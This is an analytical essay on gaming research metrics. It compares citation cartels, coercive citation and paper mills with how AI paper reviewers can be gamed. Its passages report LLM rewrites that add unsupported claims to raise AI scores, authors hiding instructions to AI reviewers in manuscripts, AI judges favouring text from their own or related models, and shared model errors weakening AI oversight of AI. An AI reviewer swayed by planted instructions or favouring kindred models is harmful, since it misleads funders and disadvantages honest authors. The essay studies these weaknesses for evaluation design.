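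Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong surveyed researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business about such requests and published the results in *Science* in 2012. They counted a request as coercive only if the editor asked for citations to the editor's own journal without saying that the paper lacked any, and without suggesting particular articles, authors or areas of research, according to HAI Controversies' *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012). Respondents named 175 journals. Of the 6,672 people who replied, 40% knew of the practice and half of those had experienced it, according to The Conversation.

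*Coercive citations in academic journals* (Masip, 2012) reports that 86% of the survey's respondents considered coercion inappropriate, yet 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting a paper to a journal known for coercion, so many who disapproved of the practice were evidently prepared to comply with it.

In *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, Fong and Wilhite (2017) extended the work to 18 disciplines. They sent surveys to more than 110,000 scholars and received over 12,000 responses, and 14.1% of respondents reported coercion by an editor, according to *Cite-seeing and reviewing*. Only about one in nine scholars replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate could be lower.

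A recent case shows how much a citation requirement can add to a journal's Impact Factor. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers research misconduct, examined the *International Journal of Surgery* and its sister journals in *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026). The journals told authors to follow and cite reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should include. The journals' founder, who still edits several of them, had co-written some of these guidelines and published them in the *International Journal of Surgery*.

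Many authors complied. In 2024, 1,509 of the 1,568 papers in one sister journal cited the founder's work, as did 573 of 1,207 in another. New versions of the guidelines came out every two years, so there was always a version recent enough to count toward the Impact Factor. The bibliometrician Lokman Meho found that three guideline papers received 1,185 citations in 2022 and accounted for 3.4 points of the journal's Impact Factor of 15.3, more than a fifth of the score. These figures imply that the calculation divided citations by about 350 articles and reviews.

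The requirement explains only part of the rise. Two popular reviews about COVID-19 added another five points, and without all five papers the figure would have been 6.9. Mario Malički of Stanford University supports broad requirements to cite guidelines, and told Retraction Watch that rankings could easily exclude such citations.

Retraction Watch published its investigation on 12 March 2026. A week later Clarivate stopped adding new papers from six of the journals to its Web of Science database while it re-evaluated them, as Retraction Watch reported in June. Clarivate cited concerns about content quality and declined to give details. In April Retraction Watch (2026) reported that the publisher, Wolters Kluwer, had dropped the citation requirement. Meho welcomed this but said the effects on Impact Factors would not reverse quickly.

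Clarivate removes about 85% of the journals it puts on hold. By late November Retraction Watch had reported no final decision on these six. Clarivate might still lift those holds, as it did for the journal *Heliyon* in May after an internal audit and hundreds of retractions (Retraction Watch, *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*). Clarivate also acts without help from journalists, and in 2025 it withheld Impact Factors from 20 journals for excessive self-citation and citation stacking (Retraction Watch, 2025). But the surgery journal's Impact Factor had reached double figures in 2021, five years before the hold.

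### What an automated rewrite does to AI scores

Baumann and colleagues tested whether a paper's AI score can rise without any new science. They had language models rewrite 60 papers from the ICLR 2026 conference, at a cost of about $0.25 per rewrite, and nobody checked the results. AI reviewers scored the original and rewritten versions from 1 to 10. The researchers tried 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination.

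After the rewrite, more papers received higher scores than lower ones. Most of the changes were stylistic. The rest mostly added claims with no basis in the paper's experiments, such as new interpretations of the results. An author who submitted such a version without reading it could get a higher score for a less accurate paper.

An increase of 0.45 is small on ICLR's scale, where 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 marginally above it, but it could change many decisions when papers compete for limited places. Suppose a conference accepted the 30% of papers with the highest AI scores, and the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. A randomly chosen paper would have a 30% chance of acceptance. If only its author used a rewrite that added 0.45 points, the chance would rise to 47%. If every other author used one and this author did not, it would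 fall to 17%. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the figures would be 38% and 23%.

When every author rewrites, the average chance returns to 30% and nobody has gained. But an author who stops alone is at a disadvantage, so the practice could spread among people who see no value in it. Many authors in Wilhite and Fong's survey were in a similar position.

Rewriting also made the papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues converted each paper's abstract and introduction into a list of numbers that represents its language and meaning, then compared the lists in pairs. Average similarity rose by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. The researchers warn of an "intellectual monoculture", in which authors drift towards whatever style the AI reviewers reward. The research in each paper was already complete, so the result shows convergence in how authors would present their work but can't show whether they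 would also choose more similar topics or methods.

Other experiments suggest that testing a single rewrite may understate how much revision can raise AI scores. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes a study in which repeated revision raised papers' scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale, with no change to their evidence. It also cites a study in which repeated revision did not consistently help.

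AI reviewers' sensitivity to presentation would matter less if they were equally sensitive to flaws in the science. Wang and colleagues report an experiment with 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. Some alterations removed support that the paper's argument needed, and others were harmless. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The AAAI-26 system did better with planted errors, which suggests that this weakness depends heavily on how organisers set up the reviewer.

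Some authors have gone beyond adjusting their style and have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, a practice most conferences forbid. Wang and colleagues find only limited evidence so far that manipulation of any kind has changed official decisions. This is weak reassurance, because few conferences or funders have based decisions on AI scores, so authors have had little reason to pursue them.

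### Does ChatGPT reward complicated writing?

Baumann and colleagues measured the effect of a whole rewrite, which changes many things at once. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, examined particular features of style in the abstracts of 99,277 journal articles that universities submitted to REF 2021. Three ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract alone. Kousha and Thelwall compared the average of these scores with simple measures of style, then did the same with the average REF score of the department that submitted the article.

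One of the measures was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs to follow a text. It rises with words per sentence and syllables per word. For each measure, the table gives the number of the REF's 34 subject areas in which that measure had a statistically significant correlation with the scores.

| Feature of the abstract | ChatGPT scores | Departmental REF scores |
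|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid grade level | 23 positive, 1 negative | 9 positive, 6 negative |
| Number of words | 22 positive, 7 negative | 3 positive, 12 negative |

In engineering, for example, the correlation between the reading grade level of abstracts and score was 0.215 for ChatGPT and 0.073 for the REF. In modern languages and linguistics, departments with higher REF scores tended to have more readable abstracts (correlation −0.163).

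Abstract length had no consistent effect on ChatGPT scores across fields. Longer abstracts tended to score higher in history and philosophy but lower in clinical medicine, perhaps because medical journals often require a fixed structure and set strict word limits.

These correlations could reflect bias or quality. Difficult research may need technical words, and a sophisticated method may make a study both better and harder to describe simply. If so, higher average ChatGPT scores for such abstracts would be justified. Kousha and Thelwall suspect bias because complexity is more strongly linked to ChatGPT's scores than to the experts' scores. Citations also show a different pattern, as their correlations with grade level were generally weaker and usually negative.

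Part of the gap between ChatGPT and the experts could come from the use of departmental averages, which weaken the REF correlations but not ChatGPT's. To check this, Kousha and Thelwall used 500 articles with individual scores in each of six health and life-science areas, and the gap remained. The correlation between grade level and score was 0.329 for ChatGPT and 0.124 for the human scores in clinical medicine, and 0.294 and 0.137 in psychology. But Thelwall, not REF panels, gave the human scores in this smaller set. These scores help to rule out departmental averages as the whole explanation, but they don't show what specialists would reward.

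The study gives reason to suspect bias but does not prove it. Kousha and Thelwall did not test whether changing the abstracts changed the scores, and they say they have not shown cause and effect. Baumann and colleagues altered whole papers and did not isolate complexity. An experiment that varied an abstract's readability without changing its content would be the natural way to connect the two findings.

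Style accounts for only a small part of the differences between ChatGPT's scores. Even the correlation of 0.329 corresponds to about 11% of the variation in rank (0.329² ≈ 0.11). But authors can change style far more easily than the quality of a study. An author who has finished a paper a week before the deadline has time to rewrite the abstract several times but not to run a better experiment.

### How tailoring differs from gaming citations

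An author working alone can tailor a paper for a higher AI score before submitting it. Gaming citations is slower, and most forms of it need other people's help. The surgery journals needed thousands of authors to follow an instruction. Researchers can cite themselves without help, but they still have to publish new papers to put the citations in.

| | Self-citation | Required citations | Tailored text |
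|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | The author | An editor and many authors | The author |
| When the score can rise | After further papers appear | A year or more later | At once |
| What outsiders can examine | Citations in a public database | Citations and the journal's instructions | Often only the final paper |

If a funder uses a widely available model, or one that scores papers similarly, an applicant can also score several drafts and submit the best. Citation counts don't allow this, because no researcher can find out in advance how many citations a paper will receive. Part of the AI score is luck, so the best of ten drafts on one run will usually score lower on the next, but it will keep any advantage that comes from features the model favors on every run.

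Tailoring is also harder to detect. Meho could use a database to count citations to three guideline papers, and Baccini and colleagues could compare Italy with ten other countries, but the text of a tailored paper provides much less evidence. Software may find signs that a language model wrote part of it, but cannot distinguish tailoring from correcting English, which many authors use these models to do. Organisers would do better to look for patterns across many papers, as Baccini and colleagues did for countries. A steady rise in the length or complexity of abstracts after a funder adopts AI scoring would be a warning, even if nobody could tell which authors were responsible.

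If organisers notice a problem, they can correct AI scores faster than Clarivate can correct an Impact Factor, because rescoring the same papers with another model takes a day or two. This helps only before they announce the results, since few funders will take back a grant just because a different model would have ranked the application lower.

### Should clearer writing earn credit?

Defenders of AI reviewers can reply that making a paper clearer improves it. Clear papers help readers, and the REF's definition of rigour includes the coherence of the argument. As some direct support for this view, Wang and colleagues cite a system that revises a paper's presentation without changing its core scientific content, and experts often preferred the revised versions. Cheap editing may also be fairer to researchers who write in a second language, whose work reviewers might otherwise underrate because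 of its English.

The reply is a good reason not to treat every AI-assisted revision as cheating. Wang and colleagues sensibly distinguish legitimate revision, which improves the work or makes it easier to assess, from manipulation, which changes the evaluator's judgement without a matching change in what the evidence supports. Explaining a study's limitations more clearly is legitimate, but revising the discussion in a way that leads the reviewer to overlook them is manipulation, though the two revisions may look alike.

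It is much less clear that papers in the rewriting experiment scored higher because they were clearer. When Baumann and colleagues analysed the edits, they found stylistic changes and unsupported additions. In a more convincing test, experts would compare the two versions of each paper without knowing which was which. If they also preferred the rewrites, at least part of the 0.45-point gain would be deserved. But Kousha and Thelwall linked higher ChatGPT scores to text that is harder to read. An author who wrote that way to raise a score would make the paper worse for human readers.

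Even real improvements in presentation can make papers harder to assess. When good writing took time and skill, a careful text was some evidence of careful research. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 18,787 ICLR submissions in which the link between acceptance and later citations weakened after ChatGPT appeared. Its author suggests that good presentation became less informative once it was easy to produce, and that reviewers had less attention to give each paper as submissions increased. The data don't show how much each contributed. If the first explanation is right, the problem affects human reviewers too, and it will affect an AI judge more if the judge relies heavily on presentation.

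### Are human reviewers any harder to influence?

Human reviewers also respond to things other than the science. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* mentions a survey of 220 researchers at an American environmental health institute, in which 22.7% reported that reviewers had asked them for unnecessary references to the reviewers' own work. An author who adds such references is tailoring the paper to a human judge. Baumann and colleagues write that in the NeurIPS experiments on reviewer disagreement, other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

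Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors are spread across many people. A paper that pleases one reviewer may irritate the next, and some of these effects cancel when a committee combines its opinions, so much of the human error is noise, in the terms used for citation indicators. More of the AI error is bias, because models trained on similar data tend to reward the same features, and one rewrite can raise a paper's score with several of them.

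This is largely right, but they go too far when they say that there is no universal way to influence human reviewers. Fluent English, a confident tone and a fashionable topic probably help with most of them. The difference between human and AI reviewers is therefore one of degree. It is larger in practice because authors can test fifty drafts of the same paper on an AI reviewer, but they cannot test drafts on their actual human reviewers, who see a paper once or twice and may remember an earlier version.

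The comparison supports using human and AI reviewers together more than using either alone. A paper tailored to AI reviewers still has to convince a person who may dislike its style, and an AI reviewer has no reason to favour a paper for citing a committee member. This protection depends on human reviewers reading the paper before they see the AI review, because if they adopt its opinion, anyone who has influenced the AI reviewer has also influenced them.

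### Do models change too fast to be a target?

Citation rules can stay the same for a decade, but AI companies replace their models every few months. A phrase that raises scores from one version may not raise them from the next, so an author who studied a particular model might be wasting time. Wang and colleagues report that AI reviewers built on different models vary considerably in how easily hidden instructions affect them, which suggests that developers can make models more resistant to them.

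The evidence on general changes of style is less encouraging. The rewrites in Baumann and colleagues' experiment raised scores with three reviewing models from two companies. Rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March 2026) were more effective than those by GPT-5.1 (November 2025) with every reviewing model. Authors can therefore ask the latest model for a rewrite without studying the reviewing model, and progress in AI improves their tool as well as the reviewer's. Models newer than those tested may be harder to influence, so a conference that planned to rely on one would need to repeat the experiment with it.

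Frequent changes are also a problem for the organisers, because a national assessment needs to score all papers in a round the same way. Otherwise, a department's result could depend on the week when its papers were scored. The organisers would have to choose a model and keep it until the round ended. They could keep the choice secret, which would make rehearsal less precise, but authors could still aim for preferences that many models share. Secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from testing the model for bias before it affected anyone's budget.

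## Can AI systems form the equivalent of a citation cartel?

A citation cartel needs partners who agree to cite one another. AI judges could distort scores in a similar way without any agreement if they favour text from related models or make the same mistakes.

### How citation stacking works

A cartel between journals takes the form of citation stacking, in which one journal (the donor) cites another (the recipient) unusually often. Suppose the recipient published 100 articles and reviews in the past two years, and they received 150 citations this year. Its Impact Factor is 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5. If the donor also publishes a single review article that cites each of those 100 papers once, the Impact Factor rises to 250 ÷ 100 = 2.5.

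Citation stacking, in which a donor journal inflates the citation count of a recipient journal, is harder to notice than self-citation because the extra citations come from outside the recipient, as ordinary recognition does. The donor may help because it has ties to the recipient. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) notes that donors in known cases often shared a publisher or editors with the recipient, and mentions a 2011 case in which two papers in other journals raised one journal's Impact Factor by 25%.

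A Brazilian case drew wide attention to the practice in 2013. Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* that editors of several Brazilian journals had published articles with hundreds of references to one another's journals. Thomson Reuters, which then compiled the Impact Factor, withheld the scores of four of the journals. One editor blamed the government agency that evaluates graduate programmes, which considered the Impact Factors of the journals where students published. Few students wanted to publish in Brazilian journals with low scores, so the journals had little chance of raising them.

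### How investigators find it

Two journals on the same subject will cite each other often, so investigators first need to know how many citations to expect. Kojaku and colleagues developed a method for this called CIDRE (short for "citation donors and recipients") and applied it to 48,821 journals. It has four steps:

1. Sort the journals into blocks with similar citation patterns, which roughly match research fields.
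2. Calculate the expected number of citations from each journal to each other journal, given their sizes and fields.
3. Mark the citations from one journal to another as excessive if there are too many to be due to chance and more than half of them fall in the two years that count towards the Impact Factor.
4. Remove every journal for which excessive citations within the group make up less than 15% of the citations it gives and less than 15% of those it receives. Repeat this until no more journals drop out. Connected journals that remain form a suspicious group if they exchange at least 50 citations.

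The formula for the second step is:

Expected citations from A to B = (citations A gives × citations B receives × citations from A's field to B's field) ÷ (citations A's field gives × citations B's field receives)

The recipient in the example above receives 250 citations. Suppose the donor gives 4,000, and both journals belong to a field that gives and receives 100,000, of which 80,000 stay within the field. The expected number of citations from donor to recipient is 4,000 × 250 × 80,000 ÷ (100,000 × 100,000) = 8. The actual number, 100, is far too high to be due to chance.

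Kojaku and colleagues compared their results with 22 groups of journals that had lost their Impact Factors for stacking. CIDRE detected 12 of the groups, including 10 before they were suspended. Standard methods, which look only for closely connected journals, found none.

CIDRE also detected 159 groups whose journals had not lost their Impact Factors. In more than half of these groups, a single paper or author supplied many of the citations. One of the groups for 2019 included the *International Journal of Surgery*, which had published guidelines that authors were required to cite. Two sister journals cited one of these guideline papers 483 times that year, and without those citations the journal's Impact Factor would have been 20% lower. Kojaku and colleagues described this pattern about six years before Clarivate put journals from the same family on hold.

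Other groups had innocent explanations. The *Keats-Shelley Journal*'s annual bibliography for 2015 had 40 pages of references and cited seven other literary journals 119 times. Without those citations, the seven journals' Impact Factors would have been at least 57% lower. The bibliography serves readers, but it distorted the scores as much as a cartel might have.

*Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) tested CIDRE on 1.96 billion openly available citations. CIDRE detected none of 15 donor–recipient pairs that Clarivate had named between 2018 and 2023. Missing data explain some of the failures, because several publishers, including those of some donor journals, do not deposit their reference lists in the open database.

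Two of the missed pairs had good data, and CIDRE's fourth step caused those misses. The 100 citations in the example make up 40% of the citations the recipient receives but only 2.5% of those the much larger donor gives, so the donor drops out. The recipient then has no excessive citations left and drops out too. Lowering the threshold for donors didn't help because it merged the pairs into groups that were far too large.

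Mohasel Arjomandi then looked only at recipients. This version flagged 10 of 28 journals (36%) that Clarivate had listed for stacking, about ten times the 3.4% rate for all journals and five times the rate for journals of similar size. It flagged *Granular Computing* every year from 2016 to 2020, before Clarivate listed the journal in 2023.

But 3.4% of the 29,611 journals tested is about 1,000, so only one flagged journal in a hundred was among the ten. Clarivate may have missed some of the others. Many probably have harmless reasons for their citations, such as shared authors between two journals run by the same learned society. Mohasel Arjomandi treats the flagged journals as candidates for expert review, and the flags don't justify a stronger conclusion.

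### Clarivate's decisions and the complaints about them

Clarivate withholds, or "suppresses", a journal's Impact Factor when concentrated citations distort it. Clarivate doesn't publish its exact thresholds, but its *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) gives the main figures for each case. For self-citation, these are the share of the Impact Factor's citations that came from the journal itself, which ranged from 49% to 92%, and the effect on the journal's rank.

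For citation stacking, Clarivate reports what share of the recipient journal's Impact Factor citations came from the donor journal. It also reports what share of the donor's citations to the recipient went to papers from the two years that count toward the Impact Factor. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the Impact Factor citations for the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and 83% of its citations to that journal fell in the two-year window. *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17% of those for *Chemical Methodologies*, with 87% in the window. All four journals lost their Impact Factors.

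The number of journals Clarivate suppresses each year has varied widely. It suppressed 33 for self-citation in 2020, 10 in 2021 and three in 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *Seventeen journals lose impact factors for suspected citation manipulation* (2024). There were four in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Part of the rise in 2024 came from the addition of 7,200 journals to the rankings, so it doesn't show that manipulation became more common. Mohasel Arjomandi counts eight journals listed for stacking in the 2025 and 2026 releases together, which leaves four for 2026. The 2026 edition covers 22,643 journals, according to KTU Library's *Clarivate Analytics journal metrics for 2025 and a webinar* (2026), so suppression remains very rare.

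Some publishers object that Clarivate mistakes a shared specialty for manipulation. The head of the company that publishes *Chemical Methodologies* told Retraction Watch (2025) that the citations reflected "genuine scientific overlap in research scope". Wiley, which publishes the donor journal, investigated, found no integrity problems, and appealed. Clarivate says it presumes no motive and accuses nobody of wrongdoing, but a journal without an Impact Factor loses authors regardless of why it doesn't have one.

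The objection has some force, because in a specialty with only a few journals, each will naturally receive a large share of its citations from one or two others. Mohasel Arjomandi tried a simple rule that flagged any journal with at least 43% of its citations from a single other journal. The rule flagged 6% of the smallest tenth of journals and 0.2% of the largest tenth.

Clarivate doesn't seem to use such a simple rule. Of the 28 stacking cases in the audit, 25 were in the larger 60% of journals, though a large journal can also belong to a small field. A shared specialty also doesn't explain well why a donor would send 87% of its citations to the two years that count, because researchers in most fields cite plenty of papers more than two years old. A sudden advance in the field could explain it, and the publisher of *Chemical Methodologies* did point to recent breakthroughs.

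### Citations from paper mills

Papers can also raise one another's citation counts without a journal's help. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues studied this in a 2026 preprint on 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact cancer journals. They used a small language model to look for signs that a paper came from a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers. The model, described in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, compares titles and abstracts with those of retracted paper-mill articles.

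The model flagged 4,085 papers, or 12.3%, and 19 of the 20 journals had at least one flagged paper. Xu (2026), in *China Science Daily*, reports that flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the others, with the largest gap in the first few years after publication. Flagged papers also tended to cite other flagged papers. According to Barnett, this is because a customer who buys a paper from a mill also gets citations from the mill's other papers. Barnett and colleagues estimated that suspect papers raised the two-year citation rate of the *Journal of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research* by 10% to 21% a year.

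Adam Day, who founded the research-data company Clear Skies, told Xu that the model sometimes flags genuine papers. Barnett accepts that some of the 4,085 papers may be genuine but thinks the sample is large enough for the overall pattern to hold. His reasoning is sound if the errors are random, since genuine papers in the flagged group would then make the difference in citations look smaller than it is. It is weaker if the model tends to flag genuine papers on fashionable topics, because those would attract citations quickly and cite one another anyway.

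*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published the study. According to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), the flagged papers had fewer readers than the others despite their extra citations. Fashionable topics would normally bring more readers as well as more citations, so the low readership makes Barnett's explanation more convincing.

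AI has made it easier to produce papers whose only purpose is to cite others. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a network that used language models to rephrase genuine research and posted the results on preprint servers, apparently to inflate citation counts. Such a network still has to place its citations where databases can count them.

### Rings of reviewers

Reviewers can exchange favourable reviews instead of citations. In a 2021 article in *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist Michael Littman described collusion rings that do this at computer science conferences. Members tell one another the titles of their submissions, although reviewers should not know who wrote a paper. Conferences let reviewers state which papers they would like to review, so members request one another's papers. They conceal their connections and give high scores whatever the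 quality.

These favours don't appear in any public database, though a conference may find them in its own private records of who asked to review what. Rings are easier to expose when publishers name the people who handled each paper. Fisch (2026), in *Uncovering a “citation ring”*, reports on a computer scientist with more than 440 articles in ten years and a network of over 1,000 co-authors. María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, an economist at the University of Seville, used publishers' public information about editors to argue that members of the network passed review assignments to one another and then pressed authors to cite the group. The computer scientist denies any coordination, pressure or exchange.

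### Favour without an agreement

An AI version of a reviewer ring would need judges that recognised one another's work and gave it higher scores in exchange for the same treatment. People could also build one deliberately. For example, a company that sold both a writing assistant and an AI reviewer could train the reviewer to reward the assistant's style.

Most of the evidence concerns self-preference, the tendency of an AI judge to score text from its own or a related model more highly than the text deserves. A language model learns which sequences of words are likely, and further training makes it prefer some kinds of answer to others. If an author writes with the same model that a journal uses to judge papers, the text will suit the judge's preferences without anyone planning it. This is simpler than a citation cartel because nobody has to return a favour, and the author may not know which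 model the journal uses.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested in 2024 whether models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 favour their own summaries. The models could often tell their own summaries from those by other models or people, and further training that improved this ability also made them favour their own summaries more. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a less obvious form of this bias. Developers often train a new model on text that an existing model wrote, and when the existing model acts as judge, it tends to favour the new model's output. The two models may have different names and come from different companies.

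*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) extended the finding to models that are merely similar. Judges gave higher scores to the models most similar to themselves. The paper measured similarity by how much two models' mistakes overlap, after adjusting for agreement by chance. The adjustment is needed because two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them even if their errors are unrelated.

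Developers have since replaced the models in these three studies. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size may differ in current models. Researchers also measured it mostly on ordinary questions and summaries, not scientific papers.

A high score for a related model could also be deserved. Suppose judge A gives texts by model A an average of 7.5 and texts by model B an average of 7.0, while judge B gives them 7.1 and 7.2. Model A's texts lead by 0.5 points with judge A and trail by 0.1 with judge B. If the judges otherwise value quality in the same way, any real difference in quality affects both results equally. The 0.6-point difference between the two results then comes from self-preference, with 0.3 points from each judge if their self-preference is equally strong.

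This comparison can't detect a preference that both judges share. If each judge adds a point to any text that an AI system wrote, the extra points cancel out between the two models but put human authors at a disadvantage. The former editors' verdict therefore mattered a great deal in King and Worthington's comparison of AI and human reviews.

Shared preferences among models may matter more to authors than self-preference, since Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting papers with OpenAI's models also raised their scores from Anthropic's Claude.

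### How similar are AI reviews?

Baumann and colleagues also compared the ICLR 2026 reviews with one another, using the same method as for the rewritten papers. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The difference is statistically clear but small. If both sets of similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of AI-generated reviews will be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time.

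The differences were much larger when Baumann and colleagues reviewed 60 of the papers again, using the same reviewing system throughout. The table gives the average similarity between reviews of different papers.

| Reviews | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.470 |
| Claude | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.646 |

Reviews of the same paper were also more alike when AI wrote them (0.882, against 0.811 for human reviews). Some of this comes from stock phrases. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. But the difference grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions in the reviews, so standard summaries don't explain the difference.

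The real reviews may have differed less because the conference's own reviewers used whatever models and instructions they liked, and some probably edited the results. If so, organisers who give every paper to one official system will get more uniform reviews than they do now, when reviewers use AI on their own initiative.

The AI scores for these 60 papers correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores, even though the models' average scores differed. GPT's scores averaged 7.3 out of 10, Claude's 6.1 and the human reviewers' 4.3.

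Agreement between judges is good when it comes from the same correct observation. Two reviewers who find the same broken proof, for example, should both give a low score. But the AI reviewers' scores correlate only weakly with human scores, which suggests that much of their agreement has another source.

### What extra judges add to a panel

Organisers might hope to solve the problem by averaging the scores of many AI judges, since averaging reduces noise. It works poorly if the judges share their errors. When each judge's scores vary equally and all pairs of judges are equally correlated, the correlation between a panel's average and a human score is:

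Panel's correlation = r × √n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1) × c)

Here n is the number of AI judges, r is the correlation of each judge with the human score, and c is the correlation between any two judges. The middle column of the table uses the figures from Baumann and colleagues, r = 0.15 and c = 0.49. The last column shows what would happen if r stayed the same but c were 0.10.

| AI judges on the panel | Correlation if c = 0.49 | Correlation if c = 0.10 |
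|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Ten similar judges do only slightly better than two, and no number of them can exceed 0.21. Two judges with little in common already come close to that limit. A conference that announced a unanimous verdict from ten AI reviewers would mislead authors about how much evidence it had. The calculation uses human scores as the standard, so it can't rule out that the AI reviewers share an insight that people lack.

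Shared mistakes matter even more when a panel is supposed to catch serious errors. Suppose three judges each overlook 10% of flawed papers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook only 0.1% of flawed papers (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose half of each judge's failures come from a weakness all three share, such as a statistical error that none of them can detect. All three will then overlook at least 5% of flawed papers, fifty times as many, although each judge alone still overlooks 10%.

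Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as they became more capable, and warned that this could undermine the use of AI to evaluate and supervise other AI. If the trend has continued since early 2025, using models from several companies now gives less protection against shared mistakes than it did then. But better models also make fewer mistakes. If each of three judges overlooked only 2% of flawed papers, no more than 2% would get past all three, even if their mistakes were identical.

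### Can outsiders detect it?

A cartel's citations count only if they appear in published papers, so the cartel can't avoid leaving a record. Anyone with the data can compare the number of citations between two journals with the number expected from their sizes and fields, although this method has gaps and raises many false alarms.

Shared origins leave no such record, so a high score from a related model looks like any other high score. To calculate an expected score and look for an excess, as CIDRE does with citations, an investigator would have to know which model helped write each paper and which model judged it. Authors often don't disclose which model they used, and conferences may keep the judging model confidential. Even if both were public, AI companies reveal little about their training data, so an investigator might not know that one model had learned from another's output. The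 open citation data had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it lacked reference lists from some of the donor journals.

Investigators can give several AI judges the same papers with planted errors and count how often the models miss the same ones. They could not expect honest results if they gave test papers to a suspected ring of human reviewers. The test can reveal a weakness that the models share even if investigators do not know its cause. However, it reveals only weaknesses that investigators thought to test, and they need access to the exact models and instructions that the conference or funder uses.

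## Do AI judges favour some fields, topics or authors?

An assessment method can agree fairly well with experts overall and still underrate some kinds of research or researchers. Specialists in bibliometrics have studied this problem in citation counts for decades and have a partial remedy. With AI judges, the main difficulty is telling whether a group's low scores reflect bias or weaker work.

### How field normalisation works

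Raw citation counts can mislead when papers come from different fields, because some fields average more citations than others. Field normalisation corrects for this by dividing each paper's count by the average for its field and year. Suppose a mathematics paper has 12 citations and a cell biology paper from the same year has 30. If the average is 4 in mathematics and 30 in cell biology, the mathematics paper scores 12 ÷ 4 = 3 and the cell biology paper scores 30 ÷ 30 = 1. The year matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

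A paper's field-normalised citation score depends on how broadly analysts define its field. Suppose half of the mathematics papers belong to a specialty that averages 2 citations and half to one that averages 6. The average for mathematics is 4, so a typical paper scores 0.5 in the less cited specialty and 1.5 in the more cited one, even if the work is equally good. Thelwall warns in *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models* (2025) that comparisons of departments within a broad field favour those that work in highly cited specialties.

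Normalisation also can't correct for citations that a database never recorded. Thelwall and Kurt point out in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) that researchers in some countries publish in a national literature that the major databases don't cover. An article in Portuguese about Brazilian schools may have many readers in Brazil but almost no recorded citations.

Unconventional work has a different problem because its citations come late. In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited over about 15 years, but not in the first few years. They also tended to appear in journals with lower Impact Factors. An evaluator who counts citations after three years will therefore underrate some of the most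 original work, even if the counts are perfectly normalised.

### AI scores by field, year and country

Thelwall and Kurt had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields on the REF's four-point scale, using only titles and abstracts. The articles were published in 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. Each journal contributed the same number of articles for each year, so changes in the mix of journals could not affect the averages.

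Average scores differed substantially between fields. The lowest yearly averages for biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics were higher than the highest for any other field, while veterinary science was close to the bottom. Scores also rose over time. In 101 of 104 comparisons, a field's average was higher than five years earlier.

Articles with longer titles and abstracts scored higher in all 26 fields after adjustment for year and country, and the link was statistically significant in 23 of them. Articles with a Canadian first author scored higher in every field than articles from outside the ten countries that publish most. Articles from most of the other nine countries also tended to score higher, with India as the main exception. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage over Italy, France and Germany. Year, length and country together explained about 12% of the variation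 in scores within a field.

All of these disparities might reflect real differences in quality. Canadian researchers may have better funding than most, and Thelwall and Kurt note that India spends little on research for its size. One of the low-scoring veterinary journals, *Kleintierpraxis*, published an overview of dental disease in pet rabbits for practising vets. Such an article may score poorly because its English abstract is short, which would be unfair, or because it summarises existing knowledge, in which case the low score would be correct under the REF's definition of originality.

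The rise over time could also have either cause. A model that isn't given an article's date may rate it as ordinary even if it opened up a topic in 2003. Researchers could test this by giving the model the date and instructing it to apply the standards of the time. They could test the effect of length by shortening abstracts without removing any content, and the effect of language by rewriting the same paper in more and less fluent English. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports experiments of this last kind, in which changing the wording but not the research content affected AI reviews. So AI judges can put authors with weaker English at a disadvantage even if the national averages don't show it.

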